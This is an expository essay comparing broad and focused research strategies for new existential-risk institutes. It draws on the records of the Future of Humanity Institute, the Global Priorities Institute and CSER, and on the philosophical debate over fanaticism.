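# Breadth versus focus in early-stage research programmes on existential risk

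## The choice a new existential risk programme faces

Existential risk research is the study of threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The subject runs from asteroids and engineered viruses to the moral claims of people not yet born, and a new institute usually has only a handful of researchers to cover it. Its founders can put most of them on a few shared questions, so that each paper builds on the last, or spread them over many hazards and disciplines, so that the institute misses less. Either way, they commit to a research programme, meaning a set of questions, methods and posts that will last some years and is hard to change halfway.

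### What the field studies

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks into six categories by their scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that, if they came to pass, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that never ended would meet the second condition even if nobody died of it. A world war fought with conventional weapons would meet neither, because humanity could recover.

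A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or loss of well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risks are the most severe members of this category. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays by specialists, deliberately left the category's boundary vague. They counted an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people but not an earthquake that kills 10,000, and saw no need for a precise line in between.

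*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale does not count as existential if people survive it. This matters for research planning because an institute that adopts the strict definition has a reason to pass over disasters that an institute with a looser one would study.

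Both definitions identify risks by how bad the outcome would be, whatever the cause, so the subject touches many disciplines. Bostrom's 2002 list included nuclear war, self-replicating nanotechnology, badly programmed superintelligence, physics experiments gone wrong, asteroid impacts and runaway warming, and no single science covers even half of these. He thought the "unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative nature of the subject" helped explain why so few people had worked on it.

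Bostrom and Cirkovic considered the objection that such a mixture is no more a single topic than gardening, matrix algebra and Byzantine history would be. They answered partly that different hazards can cause harm in the same ways. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and change the climate, and in many disasters much of the damage would come from the breakdown of social order. They also argued that some problems of method recur across hazards, such as biases in how people judge risk. Finally, they noted that someone who has to divide money and attention among threats must compare them, and cannot do so by studying one at a time.

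Baum (2009), reviewing the volume, counted 22 chapters by 25 authors, with 13 chapters on particular hazards. He noted that separate research communities had traditionally studied these hazards. He acknowledged that a reader might object that quality suffers when one book covers so much, and conceded that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others, but replied that only studying the risks together can show which are most pressing. This is a good argument for somebody making the comparison, but it does not settle whether a small institute should attempt it in its first years.

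### A short timeline

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when his 2002 paper appeared. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website lists the institute's home as the Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, an interdisciplinary research body whose benefactor provided the initial funding. The volume on global catastrophic risks came out in July 2008, the same month FHI held a conference on the subject.

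The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, founded in 2023. Oxford gained a second institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in 2018. GPI used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good, and existential risk was one of its topics. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 and GPI at the end of July 2025.

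### Five things that can be broad or narrow

People who argue over whether such a programme should be "broad" often mean different things by the word. At least five features of a programme can be broad or narrow, independently of one another.

| Feature | A narrow programme | A broad programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | studies one threat, such as engineered pandemics | studies many, as the 2008 volume did |
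| Questions | asks one thing, such as how likely extinction is | also asks why it would be bad, what would prevent it and how people perceive it |
| Disciplines | hires from one or two, such as philosophy | hires biologists, climate scientists, lawyers and others as well |
| Methods | relies on one way of getting answers | uses several and compares their results |
| Value assumptions | works from one view of what makes a catastrophe bad | works from several |

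Methods and value assumptions are the easiest to overlook, because a programme can cover a dozen hazards and still treat them all alike. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of method in the field. Early work took each large hazard separately and assessed the chance that it would end in catastrophe. Critics of this approach borrowed a scheme from disaster research that splits a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For a volcanic super-eruption, the hazard is the eruption and its ash. Exposure is the farmland and population within its reach, vulnerability is how easily food supplies fail under a darkened sky, and response is what governments do next, which may make matters worse. A volcanologist can estimate the hazard, but studying the other three requires agronomists, economists and political scientists,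 so a change of method can also change the disciplines a programme needs.

Even the definition of existential risk depends on value assumptions. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity". Only someone who values that development will count its failure as a disaster. Beard and Torres (2024), in a history of the field, distinguish three successive outlooks. The first was transhumanist and techno-utopian, built on the hope of remaking humanity through technology. The second was longtermism, an ethical view that they describe as concerned with creating the most value possible. The third grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Two institutes could hire from the same departments to study the same hazards and still differ over which outcomes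 to prevent first.

A programme can be narrow in some respects and broad in others, so calling it "focused" or "broad" without saying in what respect tells a founder very little. GPI was narrow in its disciplines and hazards. It kept to three disciplines, and only one hazard, artificial intelligence, has its own heading in its list of publications. But GPI was broad in the questions it studied. The list has seventeen headings, and the papers under them deal with how to add up value in an infinite universe, whether a shrinking population would end economic growth, how policymakers revise their beliefs and whether children value animals more than adults do. GPI's value assumptions are harder to classify. Its mission defined the good "in impartial terms", which rules out a good deal of moral thought, but its staff also published direct attacks on the case for giving existential risk priority,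 among them David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

### One institute and a whole field

A research field can cover more hazards when each institute focuses on just one. For example, twenty researchers might be split evenly among five institutes. If each institute studies a different hazard, the field covers five hazards, and the four researchers on each can talk every day. If every institute instead assigns one researcher to each of the same four hazards, the field covers only those four, and the five researchers on each hazard all work at different institutes.

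Philosophers of science use the term "division of cognitive labour" for how a community's researchers spread themselves across rival questions or methods. A director can set this division within an institute. Nobody sets it for a whole field, although a large funder may come close. As a field grows, one institute's choices also determine less of what the field studies. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and that very few people elsewhere worked on existential risk. Whatever those few neglected was likely to go unstudied. The same neglect by one institute would matter less now that the field produces about 150 documents a year, by Jehn and colleagues' count, provided that other institutes do not neglect the same things.

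An institute's breadth does not always reflect a decision. FHI's first major project was a study of the ethics of human enhancement, funded by the European Union, and Sandberg, who worked there, writes that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". FHI produced 40 journal papers and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, and there was some worry that it lacked a clear focus. The breadth of that record does not show that FHI's founders believed in breadth.

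### Exploration and exploitation

Much of the disagreement over breadth is about when to explore, which means trying options of unknown worth, and when to exploit, which means working on the best option known so far. Choosing a restaurant poses the same problem. Suppose a newcomer to a town has found a restaurant she would score 7 out of 10. Another, which she has never tried, has a one-in-five chance of being a 9 and is otherwise a 5. Its average is 5.8, so on her last night in town she should go to the place she knows. With ten dinners left, she should try the new one. She loses 1.2 points on average that evening, but has a one-in-five chance of gaining 2 points at each of the nine later dinners, an average gain of 3.6. Trying the new restaurant is worthwhile whenever more than three dinners remain after it.

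The simplest argument for exploring widely before specialising is that a new research programme is like the newcomer with many dinners ahead. But the comparison is loose in important ways. Researchers may spend years on a question without learning whether it was worth asking, whereas the diner knows how good a restaurant is after one meal. Existential risk makes this worse because, as Bostrom and Cirkovic stress, nobody can learn from an existential disaster afterwards, so researchers have to judge a line of work by whether its arguments and estimates survive criticism. A research question can also become more rewarding as tools and trained people accumulate, or less so once the easy results are gone, while a restaurant stays the same however often the diner visits. And unlike a single diner, a group can do both at once, with some members exploring while others exploit.

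A team can therefore explore without breadth, by putting all its members on one untested question. A project can also begin as a broad survey and then concentrate on one of the hazards it finds. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By Sandberg's account, FHI made AI one of its main subjects while that book was in progress.

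### What counts as cumulative research

Advocates of focus usually say it will make research cumulative. Research is cumulative when later papers use, correct or extend the results of earlier ones. A large output does not show this, since forty papers on different subjects may not use each other's results at all. Citations alone do not show it either. Jehn and colleagues find that work across the field tends to cite its founding texts, and they suspect that authors mostly do so to borrow a definition. A paper on crop failure that cites Bostrom only for the meaning of "existential risk" has not built on any of his findings.

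A line of work on observation selection effects passes the test. People can only look back on a past in which their ancestors survived, so a record free of extinctions may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom showed how to put an upper limit on a class of speculative risks while allowing for this effect. Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom generalised the idea in 2010 under the name "anthropic shadow". Work on the same effect then informed a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of the highest rate at which natural hazards could plausibly drive humanity extinct. In 2024 Teruji Thomas of the Global Priorities Institute argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the supposed bias does not exist. His paper also belongs to the sequence, because it depended on a definite claim to dispute. The sequence runs through two institutes,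 which shows that researchers with different employers can work on the same question.

### Where the positions part

People defend four positions on this choice. Some would start with a few shared questions, arguing that a small group makes progress when its members can use one another's results. Others would search widely first, arguing that it is too early for anyone to know which questions deserve that effort. Pluralists want a field to keep several definitions, methods and value assumptions in play from the beginning, because researchers who all start from one set may never notice what it rules out. The fourth position is that each institute should be narrow and the field should get its breadth from the differences between institutes.

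These positions differ on whether concentrating on a few questions or disciplines makes research cumulative, what that leaves out, and when and how a focused programme should add more.

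## The case for starting with a few shared questions

The founders of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wanted a small group whose members worked on the same things. How to do the most good is a very broad subject, so they limited first the disciplines they hired from and then the topics they studied. The reasons they gave at the time make up much of the case for starting a programme with a few shared questions.

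### One discipline added to philosophy

GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can. *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017) recorded the founders' plans shortly before the institute opened. Hutchinson, who was then setting it up, said that academic work on the movement's questions had been "piecemeal and ad hoc". One academic would run a workshop and another would teach a course, without much coordination.

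Hutchinson also thought that these questions needed several disciplines. To find out how much good a teacher does, for example, a researcher has to know economics and several other subjects, but universities reward narrow specialisation. Still, she wanted to "double down" on philosophy and economics for the time being, and expected psychology and other fields to join in the long run.

Her reason was practical. Every institute at Oxford has to belong to a faculty. GPI belonged to philosophy, and economists prefer posts in an economics department. If GPI had tried to bring in several disciplines at once, other academics might have seen it as "philosophy plus", a philosophy group with a few guests. In an early exchange on an online forum, GPI's staff gave the same explanation for adding only economics. They wrote that thoroughly interdisciplinary groups are hard to build in a university, so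 they wanted "strong roots" in one further discipline before trying others.

The argument depends on a minimum group size, although the staff did not put it that way. A lone economist in a philosophy faculty has no colleague nearby who can check a model and no senior colleague whose reference other economists will trust. Three or four economists can do these things for one another. If a discipline contributes little until it has about three members, an institute with six posts can support two productive disciplines, but would get little from hiring one person in each of six.

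The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) took some time to establish economics alongside philosophy. In *Update on the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) activities*, a report on the institute's first full academic year, 2018–19, its director wrote that every researcher on the team with a doctorate was still a philosopher, and she made hiring economists a priority (Greaves, 2019). Economics later became established. GPI's final publication list has eight headings for economics and six for philosophy, and its training programme for economists who had not yet started a doctorate placed people at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. However, outside affiliates wrote many of the economics papers. Economics was hard to establish even though GPI had made it a priority, so a third and a fourth discipline would probably have fared worse if GPI had started them at the same time.

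### Three agendas in three years

GPI narrowed its topics more gradually. Greaves and William MacAskill listed eighteen topics in three areas in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017). The first, "cause prioritisation", was about which problems to work on. It included the long-term future, animal welfare and how to compare benefits as different as preventing blindness and raising children's test scores. The second covered problems that arise whatever the cause, such as whether to give money now or invest it and give more later. The third was about how far anyone is obliged to do any of this. Greaves and MacAskill had picked topics they thought particularly important, tractable or neglected, and said they would welcome good work on others. They did not plan to add to literatures that were already well developed.

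In February 2019, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) reissued the agenda under the same title with two areas instead of three. One was longtermism, which they defined as the view that differences in value between the actions open to us today depend mainly on their effects on the very long-term future. The other covered general problems of setting priorities. They made longtermism the main focus because it seemed plausible, would overturn much current practice if true, and had few academics working on it. They moved animal welfare, which had its own section in 2017, to an appendix of subjects that GPI would not work on for the foreseeable future, "for reasons of capacity and focus". They also moved the question of how far people are obliged to do good there, though they still thought that work on both subjects would serve the institute's mission.

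GPI's research agenda justified the shorter list by distinguishing the field from the institute. It described global priorities research as "in principle a broad umbrella" and set out the themes within it that interested GPI "at the present time". On this account, a researcher studying animal welfare at another university is doing global priorities research as much as anyone at GPI, and GPI can return to the subject without changing its purpose. GPI expected longtermism to remain its main focus for at least two years.

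Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) kept the umbrella and the two areas in the October 2020 version, and now predicted that the focus would last at least another one to two years. They grouped questions under philosophy, economics or both, so that readers from either discipline could see where to start. The contents also changed a little. Forecasting, one of the neighbouring literatures in the 2019 appendices, gained a section in the main text. A section on economic growth, population growth and inequality replaced one on economic indices.

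The 2020 agenda stressed that its entries were still "relatively broad research themes" and that the first task within each was to work out which questions were worth asking. GPI was therefore exploring as well as exploiting in these years. It had chosen one part of the subject and expected to find the best questions there by having several people work on it together.

### From a shared question to usable results

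Anyone arguing for focus has to explain why several people should achieve more by working on one question together than by working separately. GPI's founders stated some of the steps of this explanation, and the rest is a reconstruction of what their strategy requires.

The first step, a shared vocabulary, is part of the reconstruction, but the agendas contain a good example. In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that far-future effects are the primary determinant of the *value* of what we do today. The 2019 version refers to *differences* in value. Suppose two flood defences would bring the same enormous benefit in the far future, and one would also save 500 lives this century. Nearly all the value of each lies in the far future, so the case fits the 2017 definition. But the choice between them depends entirely on the 500 lives, and a view about how to set priorities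 should address what choices depend on. People who use a definition every day are likely to notice a fault like this, and the others can then use the corrected version.

Researchers who share a vocabulary can also find one another's mistakes. Six researchers working on one question form fifteen pairs who can check each other's work. Three teams of two, each with its own question, form only three such pairs, and six researchers on separate questions form none. Counting pairs exaggerates the advantage, because nobody has time to read every colleague's drafts, but having some competent readers is still better than having none. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that universities are a good place for getting ideas "battled from all sides". However, she was explaining why the institute should be in a university, and her remark doesn't show that criticism also requires focus.

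The first year's papers give that step some support. Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism, the view that in a wide class of decisions the best option is among the few with the best effects on the far future. They then argued that people *ought* to choose such options because so much is at stake. Andreas Mogensen, a colleague at the institute, replied within the same academic year that there were strong grounds to reject the principle linking the first claim to the second. A philosopher who had not been following the argument could have found the weak point, but would have had less reason to look for it.

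The critical-mass argument also applies to people outside the institute. According to *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute*, GPI aimed to found global priorities research as an academic field. It therefore needed academics elsewhere to take part. Greaves described two-day workshops at which GPI's researchers and outsiders presented unfinished work, sometimes in three-minute talks. In the summer of 2019, fourteen early-career researchers came for up to about eight weeks, and each worked closely with a member of GPI on a project close to the agenda. Ten more senior academics visited during the year.

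Greaves did not say how many people a field needs, but there are reasons to think that activities such as short talks and peer review fail when a field is too small. A three-minute talk is useful only when the audience already knows the background. A journal editor who receives a paper on a new subject has to find referees who understand it, and if only two people in the world work on that subject, each will have to referee the other. A programme that spreads six researchers over six subjects may leave every subject with too few people for these activities to work.

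GPI's founders were most explicit about careers. Hutchinson said that some very talented researchers would work for the institute only because a post at Oxford left their other academic options open. A philosopher who leaves the university system finds it hard to return at the same level, and papers on unusual topics can be hard to publish in the best journals. The institute therefore expected researchers to spend half their time on a central agenda they had drawn up together. They could spend the other half on anything, including work irrelevant to GPI that would do well in a leading journal.

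Money made this more important. Hutchinson put the cost of a permanent post at about £5 million, because the university required an endowment large enough to pay the salary from its interest. The first research posts that GPI advertised lasted four years, so whoever took them would soon need another employer to understand their work. A hiring committee can judge a record of papers in philosophy, or in economics, more easily than one divided among five disciplines. But six researchers who follow the policy do only as much work on the shared questions as three would full-time.

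The last step in the argument is that others can reuse the results. The founders' complaint about piecemeal work implies this. Greaves reported that GPI had issued thirteen working papers, most of them centrally about longtermism, and that a high proportion of its papers had more than one author. Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not that later papers depended on earlier ones. Showing that requires following one debate from paper to paper.

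### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

People often compare risky options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one project is certain to save 1,000 lives. Another has one chance in a trillion of securing a future in which ten thousand trillion people live good lives, and will otherwise achieve nothing. The second project has the higher expected value, at 10,000 lives, although it will almost certainly fail. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some outcome is so good that having that probability of achieving it is better than the sure good.

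Anyone who works on existential risk has to face the question of whether to ignore very small chances. Greaves told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, that the chance of one person's contribution tipping the balance between extinction and survival is "minuscule". If people should ignore such chances, a standard argument for working on existential risk may fail.

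The question was in GPI's agenda from the beginning. In 2017 it was a single line on whether people should maximise expected value when tiny chances of vast value are involved. The 2019 version linked it to catastrophic risk, added the question of whether any plausible alternative theory would favour different projects, and cited two academic papers. The 2020 version cited six academic works, most by people outside GPI, so the institute was joining an existing debate.

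Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argued that fanaticism is easier to accept than its denial. One argument for this begins with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 99% chance of saving ten times as many. Most people would take the 99% chance. Each further offer multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in 500 million, and the number of lives is a one followed by 2,003 zeros. Each trade seems like an improvement. If each option is better than the one before it, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last option is better than the first.

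Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used a sequence of this kind in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) to show that any theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three faults. It may be reckless and require accepting the whole series of trades. It may be timid and, at some point, require turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Critics can therefore no longer reject fanaticism merely for being absurd, since the alternatives also have absurd consequences, but the result does not establish that fanaticism is true.

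Both papers also argued that people who avoid fanaticism will let irrelevant facts guide their choices. Beckstead and Thomas pointed out that on a timid theory, a decision today can depend on how much good exists in distant places that the decision will never affect. Wilkinson, in an argument about ancient India, described someone who prefers the safe option even though she knows that learning about the distant past would make her prefer the gamble, whatever she learned.

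In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024), Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that neither of these arguments succeeds as it stands. The first relies on the principle that a choice should not depend on things it cannot affect, and the second on the principle that people should follow a preference they know they would have after learning more. Russell showed that both principles, in their general form, contradict fanaticism itself, so a fanatic cannot use them against anyone else. He also showed that restricted versions could rescue the arguments, so their defenders knew what they had to repair. Wilkinson replied in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024) by defending the premises of a related argument.

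Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2024) distinguished the view that one must take the gamble from the view that one must refuse it. Tarsney argued that the second view, in its full generality, conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences should not be circular. But the positive case for fanaticism needs more contentious premises, so he suggested that anyone who finds fanaticism hard to accept should adopt the intermediate position that neither choice is required.

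His *Expected Value, To a Point* (2025) helps locate where the problem starts. It uses a rule that almost everyone accepts: prefer one option to another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney showed that when people are very unsure how much good the world contains apart from their own choice, this rule alone requires them to maximise expected value in most ordinary cases. The rule no longer requires this when the difference in expected value comes from tiny chances of extreme outcomes.

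These papers are cumulative, since Russell's builds on the two he criticised and Wilkinson's second builds on Russell's. Researchers were also responding to one another's drafts. According to GPI's list, Russell's paper and one of those he criticised, by Beckstead and Thomas, were both published in journals in 2024, so Russell must have been reading an earlier version of theirs.

The effect on conclusions about existential risk has been smaller. Tarsney had connected the two subjects in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), which modelled how far the difficulty of predicting the future weakens the case for trying to improve it. He found that the case holds up well for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs, but for others it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*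 (2023) argued that longtermism does not fail if people treat very small probabilities as zero.

A rule of ignoring very small chances can fail when many people act together. Suppose a million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Together they would lower it by one percentage point. But if each of them ignores any chance below one in a million, none of them will act, and humanity will run the extra risk.

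Because of this debate, a critic who says that work on existential risk depends on tiny probabilities now has to explain which probabilities to ignore and accept the consequences of ignoring them. But philosophers have not settled whether fanaticism is true, and none of these papers estimates the probability of a catastrophe or helps a funder choose between work on pandemics and work on artificial intelligence.

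It is also unclear how much GPI's focus contributed. Its publication list marks Wilkinson, Thomas and Tarsney as staff, but not Beckstead or Russell, and philosophers elsewhere had been publishing on the problem for years. The institute probably sped up the exchange by employing three of the participants at various times and by releasing papers before journals had accepted them, but nothing in the sequence shows that the exchange depended on it.

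### Progress on a question that may not matter

A group can do all of this and still waste its time, because papers can build on one another even when the question isn't worth the effort. Greaves had seen this in her own career. She began in the philosophy of physics, working on how to make sense of probability if the universe splits into many branches whenever someone makes a quantum measurement. She told Wiblin and Harris that she came to feel she was "just ticking the boxes" of an academic career by writing the next article that "spun off" from her earlier ones. That research was cumulative by the definition used here, but she left it because she wanted to work on questions about how people should act.

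The features that help a focused group make progress can also keep it on a poor question. Referees and colleagues who know a debate well can judge whether its arguments are sound, but after years of working on it they are not the best people to judge whether the debate matters. Career incentives add to the problem. Hutchinson observed that the leading journals in philosophy and economics favour theoretical work, and that philosophers tend to find it boring to apply one theory to another, although this is the work that shows people how to act. A group that needs to publish in those journals will be tempted to refine the theory instead. The debate over fanaticism could be an example, with each paper improving on the last but not helping funders decide what to do.

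GPI's original mission adds to the worry. In 2017, Greaves and MacAskill wanted to develop the ideas of effective altruism rigorously, but also to win "widespread acceptance" of its core tenets among academics. People who hope to spread a set of ideas have a reason to avoid finding that the questions those ideas raise are unimportant. But the document setting out this mission also said that GPI would be as pleased with work that criticised the movement's beliefs as with work that defended them, and its staff later published papers critical of longtermism. GPI's 2019 mission statement no longer mentioned acceptance of the tenets.

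The best reply to the objection that a shared question may prove unimportant is that working broadly does not remove that risk. A lone researcher can also spend ten years on an unimportant question, with fewer colleagues to point it out. A focused group may even learn sooner whether a question was worth asking. Suppose five researchers have five candidate questions, each of which takes five years of one person's work before anybody can tell whether it matters. If each researcher takes one question, they get all five answers at the end of the fifth year. If they all work on one question at a time, they get the first answer after one year, the second after two, and the last after five. The focused group gets answers two years earlier on average, and none later, and it can use the first answer to decide what to try second.

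The calculation assumes that five people can do in one year what one person does in five. That is too optimistic when ideas need time to mature, or when the questions require five different kinds of training. The calculation also assumes that the group moves on when it should.

GPI's agendas helped make that possible. They gave reasons for choosing longtermism that a reader could dispute. They also gave a period of a year or two for that focus and kept a published list of the postponed subjects. The 2019 agenda asked whether deliberate attempts to improve the long run are intractable, and whether the expected value of humanity's continued existence might be negative. A convincing yes to either would have given GPI grounds to change its focus.

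An institute can still renew a provisional choice out of habit. People hired for their work on one subject have reasons to continue it, even if the agenda describes the focus as provisional. In October 2020, twenty months after the first prediction, GPI again chose longtermism as its main focus and left animal welfare in the appendix. That may well have been right, but it does not show whether the institute would have dropped longtermism if the first papers had gone badly.

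## The case for searching widely first

GPI's founders chose one part of a large subject and then looked for the best questions within it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older Oxford institute, tried many subjects and kept those that proved rewarding. The argument for searching widely first is that nobody can yet tell which questions in a new field deserve several people's combined effort, so a group that focuses immediately may well choose the wrong ones.

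### An opportunistic agenda

In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the institute had an "opportunistic research agenda". It would take up questions that were "amenable to analysis" and where new insights would do most to help humanity navigate its future. According to FHI's website ten years later, a question had to be critically important, neglected by others, and one that the staff had some idea how to answer. None of these criteria specified a hazard or a discipline, so the institute could add or drop subjects without changing its purpose.

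The staff discussed how to choose among subjects as one of their first topics. Sandberg says they were guided by the principle that importance often has a heavy-tailed distribution, so the best option may be worth many times as much as the second best. He concludes that it can be worth spending up to half the difference in value between the two on making the right choice.

Learning which topic is best is worth more when topics differ widely in value. Suppose one topic is worth 100 and another 10, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 55 on average, so learning which is better is worth up to 45. If the topics are worth 100 and 90, learning this is worth at most 5. The gain also grows with the number of candidates. With one topic worth 100 and nine worth 10, a random choice gives 19 on average, so finding the best is worth up to 81.

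This is a good argument for spending time on the choice if topics differ this much and researchers can identify the best ones with little work. The second condition is harder to meet, because a few weeks of reading may reveal that a topic is crowded or hopeless, but it can take years of work to learn that a promising one won't produce useful results.

### People who could work without a method

The first grant paid for a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he wanted "brainpower especially", and people who could work where no clear methodology or paradigm existed yet. Sandberg, one of the first three researchers he hired, explained some neuroscience to the interviewers and mentioned that he could design websites.

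FHI searched widely for people as well as topics. The university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimated that it offered extensions to about 30% of those it hired. Researchers had no teaching duties, and the pressure to publish in traditional journals eased over the years. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

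GPI took the opposite approach to careers, hiring people whose work a philosophy or economics department would recognise. FHI also had to take such departments into account. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and some early hires had to produce work that those panels would understand. FHI's early output looks fairly conventional. By July 2007, the small team had produced 40 journal papers, 5 books, and 43 other articles and book chapters, and had 32 more papers in preparation.

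### Two topics in the greenhouse

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its staff would notice a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract other people to it and set directions for their work. Once the topic could survive elsewhere, they would leave it to others and start on the next.

Human enhancement was FHI's first large topic. The EU-funded project ran from 2006 to 2008, and its Oxford researchers concentrated on drugs and other means of improving thinking. They published papers, reports and books, and ran workshops. By about 2010 the subject still attracted plenty of academic and public interest, but the staff had come to think it would matter much less over the coming years than global catastrophic risk or artificial intelligence. FHI turned to those, although Sandberg and some others continued to write about the ethics of neuroscience.

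FHI's work on artificial intelligence, by contrast, grew. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. Bostrom's chapter on AI then outgrew his planned book on existential risk, because the problem proved deeper and wider than he had expected. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and gave participants an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*. A study group discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. FHI hired one technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and another in 2012. In 2017 it set up a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

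By searching widely, FHI's staff learned that AI offered far more work than one chapter could hold, which they could not have known merely from believing that AI was important. The search did not lead them to the topic. Bostrom had published an estimate in the 1990s, before the institute existed, of when computers might match the human brain, and Sandberg says that AI was among the risks that worried the staff most from early on.

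Neither enhancement nor AI governance went through the whole cycle that the greenhouse image suggests. Enhancement was already popular when FHI left it, so FHI had little to hand on. The AI governance team left partly because it had grown, but also to escape restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty. Two smaller projects fit the pattern better. Research on automation and jobs continued in a separate Oxford programme, and another Oxford institute took over a study of whether insurers were all relying on the same faulty models.

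Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. He describes dozens of topics, most of them as successes of some kind, but doesn't say how many others the staff tried and abandoned. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a typical topic had a good chance of becoming a field, or whether success in AI made up for a long list of failures.

### Grants and dispersion

FHI's early breadth was partly a result of how it was funded, so it is weak evidence for a strategy of searching widely. Sandberg quotes someone at the institute who explained online that "much of the dispersion" came from a lack of unrestricted funds. Private donors gave too little, so the institute had to "chase academic funding pots". The insurance study came about this way. Amlin, a reinsurance company, provided about a fifth of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016, and Sandberg calls the research useful but "not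 a natural fit".

FHI's choices after it gained more freedom are better evidence. If it had spread its work across many topics only because of grants, it should have narrowed its focus when unrestricted money arrived. In 2017 and 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million and then £13.3 million, and Sandberg writes that this let staff expand in the ways they thought would make the most difference. During these years FHI had teams on biological risk and population ethics as well as AI, and it let researchers set up subgroups with wide autonomy.

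FHI therefore chose to study a wide range of hazards and questions when it had the resources, but by then it was much larger. At its peak it had around 40 staff, so a single subgroup could be as large as the whole institute had been in 2006. A founder with four posts cannot learn from FHI's later record how widely to spread them.

### Hot and cold searches

An argument for searching widely that does not depend on FHI's record came from Cambridge. Huw Price recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) that one of the five parts of CSER's grant-funded project on extreme technological risk dealt with reputation in science. Price thought that scientists were under strong pressure to work within the current paradigm, and that people on the fringes who talked about catastrophe might be "doubly unwelcome". In a paper for CSER's 2017 workshop on the subject, *Existential Risk, Creativity &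 Well-Adapted Science* (reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, 2024), Adrian Currie worried that science was not creative enough to deal with the extreme risks of new technology.

Currie distinguishes two ways of searching for the solution to a problem. In a cold search, people work methodically through the solutions closest to what they already expect, while in a hot search they leap to distant ones. He takes the terms from the way molecules move, slowly when cold and in erratic bounds when hot. Asked what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7, most people will say 9. Somebody searching more hotly might try 11, on the theory that the sequence is 1 followed by the odd prime numbers. Both answers fit the four numbers, but 11 counts as more distant because Currie measures distance by what people expect.

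The idea that both kinds of search are useful comes partly from research on children. Alison Gopnik and colleagues found that adults usually solve problems more efficiently than young children, but children do better when the solution depends on an unusual pattern. A long childhood may give people time to explore before they have to perform.

Currie defines an individual's creativity as how likely they are to try distant solutions, and a community's creativity as how likely its members are to explore a wide range of solutions. A community can therefore be creative even if all its members are cautious. For example, six groups of careful researchers might study how societies collapse, with one group starting from past famines, another from the design of power grids, and another from the history of epidemics. Even if each researcher stays close to what their own group believes, the groups together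 would explore a wide range of solutions. Currie adds that, in some formal models of science, a community explores more when its members cannot all see one another's results.

A director who wants a wide search therefore does not need a staff of mavericks. FHI looked for people bold enough to work without a method, but six cautious people with different starting points could also search widely. This also limits what Currie's argument can show about a single institute, because the thirty researchers could just as well work at six narrow institutes.

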